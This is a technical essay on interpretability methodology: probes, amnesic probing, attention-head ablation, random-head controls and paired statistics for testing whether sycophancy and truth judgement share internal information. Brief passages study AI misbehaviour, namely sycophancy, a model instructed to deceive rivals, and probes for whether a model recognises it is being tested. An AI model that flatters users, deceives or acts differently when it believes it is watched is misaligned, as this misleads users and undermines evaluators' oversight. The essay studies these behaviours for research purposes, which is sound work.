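Logistic regression can miss a linear score that ranks the prompts well, because it minimises a loss instead of maximising AUROC. Suppose every positive prompt scores 0, while three quarters of the negative prompts score −1 and the rest score 3. Both classes have a mean of 0, so a logistic probe trained on this score alone gives it zero weight. But a random positive outranks a random negative three quarters of the time, so the score's AUROC is 0.75.

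Finally, the probe reads only one token position. In the Sydney example, the error signal might disappear from the last token but remain at the word "Sydney", where heads after the probe's layer could still retrieve it. Refitting probes at several positions and later layers would test for this.

### Whether the model used the information

A probe can detect information that plays no part in a model's answers. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed testing whether a model uses information by removing it and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour. They studied BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They used iterative projection to remove grammatical information from its final layer, then measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

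In the experiment below, BERT could see the words it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Information removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations between words | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Whether a word starts a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

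A probe identified the start of a phrase far more accurately than the 59% from always guessing the most common label, but removing this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removal. These results apply only to the final layer. In a version of the experiment that hid the words from BERT, information about the start of a phrase mattered somewhat in the middle layers.

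The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because removing random directions was almost as harmful as removing the targeted ones. Iterative projection had removed 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of three properties, including grammatical relations.

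They then removed the information about grammatical relations by projecting out 41 directions based on class means. Word accuracy fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% when they removed random directions. With LEACE, it fell to 86.8%, compared with 93.7% for random directions. BERT therefore used information about grammatical relations, but much less than the original fall to 7.1% suggested.

Elazar and colleagues also tested whether the damage came from losing the intended property or something else. They gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained the step that predicts words. Accuracy rose to 97.3% for broad parts of speech, so the missing labels could account for the damage there. It recovered only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the projection had probably removed other useful information too.

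Later layers can recover information that was removed at an early layer. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about broad parts of speech from any of the first seven layers, probes trained on later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than without the removal. If the model's behaviour survives a removal, the experimenter should therefore refit a probe on later layers to check whether they have recovered the information.

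Amnesic probing suggests a direct test of whether the two behaviours share information. The experimenter finds the truth direction, which is the difference between class means on the true-or-false prompts, and projects it out while the model answers sycophancy prompts. If the model becomes worse at distinguishing users' right beliefs from their wrong ones, and removing random directions does not have this effect, sycophancy probably depends on something along the truth direction. This test complements head ablation, which tests the components that write the direction.

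Barez and colleagues contrast amnesic probing with activation patching, which inserts activations from another prompt to test whether those activations are enough to produce a behaviour. Steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the stream, is also no substitute for removal. Suppose the two classes differ by 2 along the probe's direction w, and a later component reads the stream along a direction r whose cosine with w is only 0.2. Removing w changes the difference in the component's input by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Adding 10w to every activation changes the input by 0.2 × 10 = 2. Steering could therefore have a large effect on behaviour even if the model hardly uses the normal variation along w.

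The direction that best reads out a variable can affect the answer less than another direction does. Jayabahu steered a model that had been told to deceive rivals, and measured how often it answered truthfully when the secret bit was 1. Steering along the direction of a probe trained on both allies and rivals, which read the bit perfectly, moved this rate only between 0.365 and 0.524. Steering along the direction of a probe trained only on allies, which ranked the bit backwards for rivals, moved it between 0.161 and 0.929. The experiment cannot show whether steering changed the model's use of the bit or only biased the model towards one answer.

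*Decodability is Not Causality* reports a similar gap for a truth probe. Ablating internal features chosen partly for how strongly they activate changed 17.6% of the model's answers, nearly three times as many as ablating the features most closely aligned with the probe's direction.

### Four kinds of evidence about a head

An ablation experiment can show that a head matters without showing what it contributes. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* separates the evidence into four steps that address different questions, and applies them to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one of its most detailed cases, Qwen2.5-7B answers questions such as what time it will be a given number of hours after another time.

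| Step | Question | Result for time arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Does zeroing the heads damage the answers? | Yes, by 1.875 nats for five heads |
| Decodability | Can a linear classifier read task information from their outputs? | Yes |
| Repair | Does restoring a head's output in the same prompt undo its damage? | Yes, 82% for the leading head |
| Transfer | Does its output carry the computation into another prompt? | No, the control had a larger effect |

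Zeroing the five heads lowered the natural log of the correct answer's probability by an average of 1.875 nats on time arithmetic. For a typical prompt, the probability fell to about 15% of its former value. On other kinds of tasks, the log-probability fell by at most 0.486 nats, so the damage was fairly specific to time arithmetic.

The 82% repair came from restoring only the leading head's normal output at the prompt's tokens. Restoring that output only at the answer's tokens repaired 6%, so the head has its effect while the model processes the prompt. Restoring the outputs of all five heads at the prompt's tokens repaired 72%.

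The leading head seems to carry broad information about the prompt, not a specific instruction to add. A further test examined whether the head's output specifies addition or subtraction, as the earlier results might suggest. Inserting its output from an addition question into a subtraction question raised the log-probability of the addition question's answer by 1.209. But inserting its output from a question requiring the same computation as the target raised the corresponding log-probability by 1.338. Other answers, including some in the wrong format, also became more likely.

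Other heads failed the transfer test differently. Restoring one head's output in Llama-3-8B repaired all the damage that ablating the head had caused on questions about digits, but transferring its output changed the log-probability by only 0.001. No head in the study passed all four steps.

The study ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and the failed transfers do not prove that transferable information was absent. As a check on the method, the study inserted a vector known to represent a task into prompts that did not specify one, which raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for a different task. A transfer test may therefore fail because the new prompt's instructions override the inserted information.

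Another transfer test would be to insert head outputs from true-or-false prompts into sycophancy prompts. The time-arithmetic case shows why this test needs outputs from prompts with right claims as a control. If outputs from prompts with right and wrong claims make the model disagree with the user equally often, they probably carry the prompt's format or some other general context.

### What to measure in the model's answers

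The simplest way to compare probes with behaviour is to compute an AUROC for the model's own answers. On each sycophancy prompt, the experimenter records

s = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities the model gives to each answer. Ranking the prompts by s gives the chance that the model favours "yes" more strongly for a random right belief than for a random wrong one. For truth judgement, "true" and "false" replace "yes" and "no". Both behavioural AUROCs can then be set beside the probes' AUROCs on the same prompts, before and after ablation.

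The experimenter should also report how often the model agrees with right and wrong beliefs separately. The rise from 28% to 81% in Gemma-2-2B's agreement with wrong beliefs, after Pandey zeroed the shared heads, could mean either that the model had lost the ability to tell right from wrong or that it had become more agreeable in general. Suppose, as an invented example, that it agreed with 90% of right beliefs before the ablation. Its ability to distinguish them is

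d′ = Φ⁻¹(0.90) − Φ⁻¹(0.28) = 1.9

If agreement with right beliefs rose to 99.7%, d′ would still be 1.9, and only the model's tendency to agree would have changed. If it rose to just 92%, d′ would fall to 0.5, and the model would have lost most of its ability to distinguish right beliefs from wrong ones.

Recording P(yes) + P(no) also helps. If this sum falls sharply, the model may no longer be answering the question, in which case a change in s is weak evidence about sycophancy.

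The table shows what each combination of results could mean for one behaviour. "Worse" means the model's answers distinguish right claims from wrong ones less well.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Model's answers | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Holds | Unchanged | The model uses a surviving copy of the information, or never used it |
| Falls | Holds | Worse | The model relied on the lost copy, or the heads also do something else that the answer needs |
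| Falls | Falls | Unchanged | The model reads the information elsewhere or in a nonlinear form, or answers without it |
| Holds | Holds | Worse | The heads affect the answer through something the probe does not read |
| Falls | Falls | Worse | The model may have used the lost information |

Further interventions can narrow down the explanations. If the refitted probe stays accurate and the answers do not change, the experimenter can project out the remaining difference between class means. A change in the answers would then suggest that the model was using the information that remained after ablation. If both probes stay accurate but the answers get worse, the heads may carry other information, such as the fact that the user holds the belief, or information that bypasses the probe's token position. If both probes and the answers get worse, restoring the heads' normal outputs should improve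 the answers, and inserting outputs from prompts with the opposite label should change the answers more than matched controls do.

The two behaviours may also fall into different rows. Suppose zeroing a set of heads lowers the frozen and refitted probes' AUROCs for both behaviours, but only the answers to sycophancy prompts get worse. The heads then supply readable information in both settings, but the model can judge bare statements without it. A joint drop in AUROC is therefore not enough to show that both behaviours use the same information.

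## Controls and statistics

Zeroing a set of heads can lower both probes' AUROCs even if the two behaviours share no information. The ablation may have damaged the model in general, the heads may serve every task, both probes may rely on the same surface cue, or how the experimenter selected the heads may have guaranteed the result. Each explanation needs its own control.

### General damage

To test whether zeroing any heads would have done the same, the experimenter repeats the ablation with random heads. For a probe P and a set of heads S, the excess drop is

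excess(P, S) = drop(P, S) − average of drop(P, R)

where each R is a random set matched to S. In the invented example, zeroing S_A lowers probe B's AUROC by 0.159 and zeroing random heads lowers it by 0.013, so the excess is 0.146. For probe A under S_B, it is 0.127 − 0.007 = 0.120.

The random heads should match S in number and layer. *Thought Anchors* (2025) ablated the heads with the most sharply peaked attention in a reasoning model, and its control ablated the same number of other heads in each layer. When the selected set grew to 512 heads, it included most of the heads in some late layers, leaving too few others for the control. The control then used the lowest-ranked heads in those layers and accepted some overlap with the selected set. This problem arises with smaller sets in models that have few heads per layer. If S_A contains five of the eight heads in a layer of Gemma-2-2B, only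 three remain for the control.

Matching control heads to the ablated heads on output size also matters, especially if the ranking favours heads with large outputs. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) ablated one head in layer 26 of Gemma 4 31B. This did 2.8 times as much damage as ablating heads with similar activation sizes, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating heads with similarly large output matrices. Much of the head's apparent importance may therefore come from how strongly it writes to the residual stream.

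*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compared five selected heads with 1,000 random sets of heads and 1,000 layer-matched sets. Ablating a selected head lowered the log-probability of the right answer on the copying task by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for layer-matched ones. No set of either kind had an average as high as 0.412. These figures average the effects of ablating heads one at a time, so sampling the sets required no extra runs. A test that zeroes whole sets needs a new run for each random set, because the effect of zeroing heads together may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

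Comparison with random heads does not test whether the damage is limited to the behaviours under study, so the experimenter also needs a control behaviour. The copying study used arithmetic as its control. Ablating the selected heads affected copying more than arithmetic by 0.139 nats, but 7.8% of random sets produced a difference at least as large. In a larger rerun planned in advance, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the share of random sets that matched or exceeded it rose to 27.4%. The selected heads clearly mattered more for copying than random heads did, but the rerun did not confirm that their effect was specific to copying.

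A control behaviour can reveal general damage only if its score has room to fall. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text, which of four objects a photo showed, while blocking selected heads from attending to the photo. In the original control, the photo showed none of the four objects and the model was already near chance, so the control could not register general damage. They replaced it with questions that the model could answer from the text alone. Blocking the selected heads' attention to the text lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.65, which showed that the new control's score could fall. Blocking their attention to the photo left that probability unchanged.

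The control probe should start with about the same d′ as the two behaviour probes, and its contrast should resemble theirs. Film reviews differ from trivia claims in topic and format, so a film-review probe might still work after the ablation of heads that copy any claim to the end of the prompt. A stricter control uses the sycophancy prompts themselves with a different label, such as whether the claimed answer is a person or a place. If zeroing S_A damages that probe too, the heads probably carry the content of the claim in general, not only whether it is wrong.

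### Heads that every task needs

Some heads matter far more than randomly chosen ones because many tasks depend on them. Li and Subramani tested for this in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks that included addition, Boolean logic, name completion and science questions. On each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated how much every head and MLP block contributed to the right answer. They defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half the prompts.

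They compared each circuit with a random set from outside it, containing the same number of heads and MLP blocks:

necessity = (accuracy with random set zeroed − accuracy with circuit zeroed) / intact accuracy

Necessity averaged 0.56, so the circuits mattered much more than random components. But they showed little or no specificity to their tasks. Zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit did, or 5.4 points more with a second method of ranking components. Mean ablation gave similar results.

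In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads). One head, in layer 4, is an attention sink, which directs most of its attention to the first token whatever the prompt contains. At the end of the prompt, it gave that token 76% of its attention. A head in layer 15 gave 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, focusing on digits in addition and on names in name completion. Ablating a head like this could produce a joint drop for sycophancy and truth judgement just because the head collects the relevant words for each.

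The results do not measure the task-specificity of attention heads alone, because MLP blocks made up more than 90% of the circuits in the two Gemma models under the main ranking method. The choice of ranking method also affected the apparent overlap. Circuits for two different tasks shared an average of 56% of their combined components, while the two ranking methods produced circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 23%. An experimenter comparing S_A with S_B should therefore use the same ranking method for both and check whether the overlap remains under another method.

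Removing the shared components from a task's circuit does not necessarily leave components specific to that task. Li and Subramani found that zeroing the addition circuit's unshared components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. For the other five tasks, zeroing the equivalent components damaged other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

The AUROC test can include the same check, using a third set of heads, S_C, that rank highest for the control behaviour. If zeroing S_C lowers probe B's AUROC as much as zeroing S_A does, the drop from zeroing S_A is not evidence of a special connection between A and B.

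In the general-damage pattern from the worked example, probe B's score still drops by 0.146 more than it does when random heads are ablated. Measured in d′, however, the control falls from 3.0 to 1.5 and B falls from 2.5 to 1.2, so each loses about half its separation.

### Badly chosen random heads

A single random set of heads can be a misleading baseline. Kadir and Sonntag chose 12 sets of 100 heads by how much attention each head gave to a relevant part of an image, then compared each set with at least 20 random sets from the same layers. In one test, they forced the heads to attend to a particular part of the image and measured how far this moved the model's answer towards the object there. The random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, and none of the 12 selected sets clearly outperformed its random sets. Two earlier studies each used only one random set, which could have made the selected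 heads look either very effective or useless.

A second test blocked the heads' attention to the image. The random sets stayed close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.007, while the two best selected sets scored 0.116 and 0.126. The spread of the random sets can therefore differ greatly between two measures on the same model, so an experimenter has to estimate it specifically for the AUROC drop.

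The number of heads also affects the comparison. In the second test, one selection method scored 0.036 with 20 heads and 0.160 with 160. Kadir and Sonntag compared the heads shared by two selection methods with the heads found by only one. In three comparisons, the shared heads had a clear effect and the unshared heads had none, but the shared sets were several times larger. When Kadir and Sonntag cut the shared sets to the same size as the unshared ones, the effect disappeared. An experimenter who zeroes the heads common to S_A and S_B, and then those only in S_A, should therefore compare equal numbers of heads.

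Layer matching can be too strict a control when every head in a layer is important. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), five heads selected for continuing sequences, such as days of the week, were all in OLMo 1B's first layer. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 80.5 percentage points, but ablating ten random sets from that layer, one set at a time, lowered it by an average of 57.5 points, with a standard deviation of 18.1. Xu attributes this to the first layer's role in processing the input. An earlier comparison used a single random set, which lowered accuracy by only 40.7 points and made the selected heads look about twice as damaging as random ones. When the selected heads are in such a layer, a drop slightly larger than the random average is weak evidence for or against a specific role for those heads.

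### Surface cues

Controls on which heads are ablated cannot correct a flaw in the contrasts. If wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones in both contrasts, both probes could track length, and zeroing heads that carry information about length would lower both AUROCs. Drawing the two contrasts from different questions prevents them from sharing names and facts, but would not remove the difference in length.

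Simple baselines can detect such cues. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) trained probes to classify questions by the level of thinking they require. Classifiers based on the wording alone did much worse than the probes, which reached 90% accuracy. The paper found no significant difference in length between the levels, but the p-value of 0.053 is weak evidence that the lengths are equal. For the AUROC test, an experimenter can score each prompt by its length, or with a classifier trained on word counts, and compute the AUROC of that score. Matching right and wrong answers on length and familiarity is safer still.

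The probes may also detect answer words. If the experimenter labels prompts by the model's behaviour and reads activations after its reply, one probe may detect "yes" and the other "true". Ablating heads that distinguish affirmative words from negative ones might then lower both probes' accuracy. Reading activations before the reply helps, but they may already encode the upcoming answer. The experimenter can also ask "Am I wrong?" in half the prompts, so that agreeing with the user requires "no".

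A template's wording can change a probe's direction even when the content is identical. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. He wrote six wordings that announced a test and six that suggested ordinary use, and put the same tasks inside every pair. Directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37. Among four Qwen2.5 models, changing only the ordinary-use wording changed the correlation between probe score and model size from 0.94 to −0.82.

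Noël also found that surface form alone largely separated the two classes in the test data. Even a direction with no information about testing recovered a substantial fraction of the published scores.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), adding unrelated text of the same length as an instruction to judge truth changed the direction of truth probes, although the instruction itself changed it more. A low cosine between sycophancy and truth directions could therefore come partly from the templates. A useful baseline is the cosine between two truth directions from different templates. If that is also low, a low cosine between the two behaviours is weak evidence that they don't share information.

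To control for wording, the experimenter can write several templates for each behaviour and use each one equally often with right and wrong claims. Training on some templates and testing on others prevents the probes from relying on one wording. Repeating the ablation for each pairing of a sycophancy template with a truth template shows whether the joint drop depends on a particular pair.

### Control tasks with random labels

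A probe may memorise which words go with which label. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to measure this. In a control task, every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can predict the label only by memorising the word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

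| Probe for parts of speech | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The linear probe and the neural-network probe did equally well on the real task, but the neural-network probe was much better at memorising, which is one reason to prefer a linear probe.

In a trivia contrast, the experimenter could give each answer, such as "Sydney", a random label and train a control probe to predict it. A control AUROC above 0.5 on held-out prompts would suggest that some answers appear in both the training and held-out prompts and that the probe has memorised their labels. If no answers appear in both, the control AUROC should be about 0.5 whatever else the probe has learned, so this control cannot detect template cues.

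Shuffling the real labels within groups shows how well a probe can predict them from group membership alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this control for probes that predicted which hidden states from a model's reasoning would lead to success. A state's position in the reasoning might have been enough to predict this, so the control shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROCs exceeded the controls' by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Shuffling labels within each template would show how well the template alone predicts the label.

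*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks, arguing that their random word labels reward pure memorisation and create a task unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained language model, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe.

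Selectivity, the real probe's AUROC minus the control probe's, is hard to interpret after an ablation. Zeroing heads that carry word identity could lower the control AUROC more than the real one, so selectivity would rise even though the real probe had become worse. Reporting the two AUROCs separately is clearer.

### Circular selection

Zeroing heads ranked for A is almost guaranteed to lower probe A's AUROC, and noise alone can produce a small drop. Suppose zeroing any one of a model's 1,024 heads has no real effect on AUROC, but each measured drop has random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The 20 heads with the largest measured drops would show an average drop of about 0.024 on the prompts used to rank them, but about zero on new prompts. The test therefore ranks heads on one set of prompts and measures AUROC on another.

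Splitting the data does not help if the experimenter selects heads because they matter for both behaviours. Zeroing those heads should lower both AUROCs on new prompts too, since the experimenter ranked heads by that effect. The result confirms that such heads exist, but it is not independent evidence that A's heads matter for B. The worked test avoids this problem by selecting S_A without B's prompts.

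Heads selected for both behaviours should be compared with heads that are equally strong for A but rank low for B. The two sets should have the same number of heads in the same layers, and zeroing either set should lower probe A's d′ by the same amount. If zeroing either set also lowers probe B's d′ by a similar amount, the damage to B probably comes from something that A's strong heads have in common, and ranking the heads for B added little. If zeroing the heads selected for both behaviours damages B much more, those heads have an additional connection with B, though they may still write unrelated information for each behaviour.

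A ranking of heads can be stable across random splits of the data and still depend on an arbitrary measurement choice. Kadir and Sonntag found that two random halves of their data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. When they changed the token positions at which they measured attention, the median overlap was only 49 heads.

Selecting heads by where they attend avoids using the probe or its labels, but the selected heads may not help with the task. Xu tested this approach on four tasks in three models. In one task, the model read where two people lived, then completed a sentence about one of them. Ablating five heads in Pythia 1B that attended to the right city raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of the five were mainly attention sinks, and Xu suggests that their output had been interfering with the task.

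Excluding attention sinks produced a different set of five heads in Pythia 1B, and ablating these lowered accuracy by 16.2 percentage points. The same rule failed in OLMo 1B, where ablating the five heads chosen this way lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, compared with 26.6 for the original five. When Xu ablated the original OLMo heads one at a time, three were helpful, one harmful and one irrelevant. Xu therefore recommends ablating every selected head separately. For a probe, this would show whether a small overall drop comes from heads with opposite effects.

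### Intervals for the difference in AUROC

The two AUROCs in a drop come from the same prompts, so a confidence interval should treat them as paired. A paired bootstrap does this in four steps:

1. draw held-out questions at random with replacement, keeping the right-answer and wrong-answer versions together;
2. compute the AUROCs with no heads zeroed, with S zeroed and with the random sets zeroed, all on the drawn prompts;
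3. calculate the excess drop;
4. repeat this about 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Pairing usually makes the interval narrower. If the two AUROCs have the same standard error s and a correlation of ρ, the standard error of their difference is

s√(2(1 − ρ))

With s at 0.02 and ρ at 0.8, this is 0.013. Treating the two as independent would give 0.028, more than twice as much.

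If every positive example scores higher than every negative one, every bootstrap resample has an AUROC of 1, so the confidence interval has zero width even though the probe might make errors on new prompts. The experimenter can instead bootstrap d′, calculated directly from the scores. If the probe is refitted, the experimenter must also repeat the training on different samples of prompts, because the probe's weights vary with the training data.

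Resampling questions does not account for the choice of template. Noël estimated the share of variation in probe scores that reflected consistent differences between models. It was 0.018 with one pair of wordings and one sample of tasks. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. These figures concern comparisons between models, but a narrow interval from a single pair of templates could be just as misleading in an ablation test. Reporting the excess drop for every pair of templates shows how much it varies.

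### Many random draws, layers and head sets

The bootstrap measures uncertainty about the prompts, while repeated random draws show whether S is unusual among sets of heads. If b of R random sets produce a drop at least as large as S does, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.048 with 20 random sets, 0.004 with 250 and 0.001 with 1,000.

This limit matters when the experimenter tests many layers or sets of heads, since some will show large drops by chance. The Holm correction sorts the p-values of m tests and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that fails. With 12 selected sets, Kadir and Sonntag needed a p-value below about 0.0042, which is impossible to reach with 20 random draws. They ran 250 draws for the two strongest sets, and both passed. An experimenter who tests both off-diagonal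 cells at five layers with four set sizes has 40 tests, and would need at least 799 random draws for any to pass.

Testing only the largest drop takes less computation. For each layer and set size, the experimenter divides the excess drop by the standard deviation of the random drops, then takes the largest result across all layers and set sizes. Each random draw goes through the same procedure, and the experimenter compares the observed maximum with the maxima from the random draws. This gives one p-value that accounts for the search. Testing every layer requires no extra runs, because a single run of the ablated model provides activations at all of them.

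### Claiming that there is no drop

The true drop may be large even when the measured drop is not statistically significant. In the one-way pattern from the worked example, B's measured excess drop under S_A is zero. If its 95% interval runs from −0.06 to 0.06, the true excess could be about 40% of the 0.146 in the original example.

To claim that there is no meaningful drop, the experimenter should set a margin before running the test and check that the upper end of the interval for the drop lies below it. The margin is easiest to justify in d′, for example as a loss of 10% of the original separation. For probe B, a 10% loss lowers d′ from 2.5 to 2.25 and AUROC from 0.961 to 0.944, a margin of 0.017. With the same AUROC margin, a probe that starts with a d′ of 4 could lose more than a quarter of its separation and still count as unchanged.

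## Experiments on uncertainty and recall, and on grammar and arithmetic

A non-exhaustive literature search in December 2026 found no published study that reports probe AUROCs for two behaviours before and after zeroing the same attention heads. Pandey comes closest, but measured the effect of zeroing heads on the model's answers, not on the probes. Two studies of other behaviours applied a classifier after removing components. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the effect on a model's factual accuracy with the effect on a probe for its uncertainty. *K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) searched for the heads that separate right from wrong examples in grammar and arithmetic.

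### A probe for whether the model knows the answer

Teplica and colleagues asked whether a model's uncertainty comes from the same components as its answers. They studied eight models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They took questions from two open-ended datasets, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, and two sets of multiple-choice exams, MMLU and ARC. They used a fifth dataset of simple facts, CounterFact, for only one of the experiments.

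They sampled 32 answers to each question and recorded the share that were correct. They then trained a logistic probe to predict this share from the last layer's activations at the last token of the question. If the model answers a question correctly 47% of the time, the ideal output is 0.47. They call this output P(IK), for "probability that I know".

They then zeroed the output of one whole attention layer or one MLP at a time, and measured the model's accuracy m and the frozen probe's average output p. If answers and uncertainty depend on the same components, both should change together, so they predicted

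m_intact − m_ablated = |p_ablated − p_intact|

The absolute value is there because severe damage sometimes raises the probe's output but rarely improves the answers.

They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. Here it can be negative, because the prediction has no parameters fitted to the data. They also shuffled the layers 10,000 times to see how well the prediction would do by chance. The prediction did better than chance (p < 0.05) in 36 of 38 model-dataset combinations, counting ARC as two datasets.

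This count overstates the agreement. R² ranged from 0.93 for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA to −0.81 for Llama 2 13B Chat on WebQuestions. It was negative in six combinations, all of which passed the significance test. If ablation at the same layers does the most damage to both measures, the prediction can do better than it does with shuffled layers even when it gets the size of the changes wrong. The paper's text gives a median R² of 0.33, but the 38 values in its appendix have a median of about 0.52.

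Removing any one layer often does little harm to larger models, so Teplica and colleagues also zeroed random subsets of components, choosing each component with a probability of 0.2. From 2,000 such trials per combination, they estimated how much each component contributed to the model's accuracy and to the probe's output. The two sets of estimates were more alike than expected by chance in 31 of 32 combinations, but the R² between them was only 0.06 to 0.53. The estimates were also rough, explaining less than 20% of the variation in accuracy in 30 of the 32 combinations. A 32-layer model has 64 components in this scheme, so each trial removed about 13, and the effect of removing that many at once may differ from the sum of their individual effects.

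### Restoring one state at a time

The third experiment used causal tracing, which a figure caption in the paper calls path patching. Path patching isolates a route from one component to another, whereas causal tracing restores the whole state at one place in the model. It has three steps:

1. run the model on a question such as "What is the owner of Google Street View?" and store its internal states;
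2. run it again with the embeddings of "Google Street View" replaced by zeros;
3. repeat the second run, but restore the stored state at one layer and token position.

Teplica and colleagues predicted that each restoration would recover the same fraction of the right answer's probability, m, as of the probe's output, p:

(m_restored − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

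They tested this on CounterFact questions for which the intact model gave the right answer a probability above 0.05. R² was above 0.6 in most cases, and the prediction beat the shuffled-location baseline at p < 0.05 in 403 of 414 model-question pairs.

One exception is that information about the answer and information about uncertainty often reached the last token through attention heads in different layers. These cannot be the same heads, so at this last stage the evidence favours separate heads carrying related information. Another exception is the Google example, where restoring the state at the word "Google" lowered the probability of the right answer, which is also "Google", but raised the probe's confidence. Teplica and colleagues regard these discrepancies as small and conclude that the probe uses the question-answering circuitry directly.

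### What whole layers and average outputs can hide

Zeroing an attention layer in Llama 3 8B removes 32 heads at once, so accuracy and P(IK) could both fall even if they depend on different heads. For example, one head might carry the answer to the last token, and another might carry a signal of how familiar the subject is.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) shows that finer interventions can change a probe's score and the model's output separately. It traced which components of Gemma-2-2B feed a concept's probe and which feed the next-token prediction. For the concept "reasoning", ablating about 130 components that fed only the probe moved its score from −21.44 to about −16.4 but never changed the model's top token. Ablating about 539 components that fed only the output changed the top token in 92% of cases and left the probe's score almost the same. The study chose components that fed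 only one of the two, so it doesn't show how many feed both. But ablating a whole layer could easily remove both probe-only and output-only components.

The probe's average output is also a poor substitute for AUROC. If a probe outputs 0.9 for every question the model can answer and 0.5 for every question it can't, with equal numbers of each, its average output is 0.7, but its AUROC is 1 because it ranks every answerable question above every unanswerable one.

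| Probe outputs after ablation | Average output | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 (no change) | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The probe still separates the questions perfectly in the second row, despite a sharp fall in its average, whereas in the third row the average is unchanged and the probe cannot separate them at all. Teplica and colleagues also found that the probe's average output roughly tracked the ablated model's accuracy, better than chance in 27 of 38 combinations. That is useful evidence about calibration, but a probe's average could track accuracy even if its outputs did not separate the questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong.

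One of their results suggests this happened. For Llama 2 13B on one part of ARC, the probe's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on questions the model got right and on those it got wrong) was 0.501, where guessing gives 0.5. Yet the ablation prediction for the same model and data had an R² of 0.84, one of the highest in the study. The probe may have put nearly every question on the same side of its cut-off while still ranking them better than chance, and its AUROC would have shown whether it did. On datasets other than CounterFact, the probes' balanced accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.78.

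Some agreement is almost inevitable when the probe reads the last layer, because the model computes its first answer token from the same state. Any ablation that changes this state substantially is likely to affect both the probe's output and that token. The probe may partly detect how strongly the model favours its next token. Similarly, Teplica and colleagues noticed that when a model was confidently wrong, the probe seemed to depend on the states that led to the wrong answer.

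The experiments therefore support the claim that the same layers tend to matter for answering and for P(IK), which is weaker than the claim that the two share heads. They do not test whether the two share a direction or a variable. The model also never had to express its uncertainty, so the experiments do not show that it uses the information the probe reads.

The experiment lacks a control behaviour or probe that should not depend on the same layers. Shuffling layers is not a substitute, because zeroing a layer that the model needs to produce coherent text would damage both measures and so improve the fit. Teplica and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing an early or late MLP sometimes causes such damage. They repeated the experiment with arithmetic questions and found the same agreement in 11 of 12 combinations. This could mean that shared circuits are common, but general damage would produce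 the same result. Comparing the TriviaQA probe's responses with the model's arithmetic accuracy would help distinguish these explanations, since a match as close as the one with TriviaQA accuracy would point to general damage.

### A separability score for grammar and arithmetic

Chowdhary and colleagues studied individual heads, and their classifier was a refitted probe. They gave Gemma-9B matched right and wrong examples of three kinds, each framed as a yes-or-no question:

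- grammar, such as "that actress" against "that actresses";
- arithmetic, such as 1338 + 88 = 1426 against 1338 + 88 = 2139;
- word problems, such as whether Tim has 3 or 5 apples left after eating 2 of his 5.

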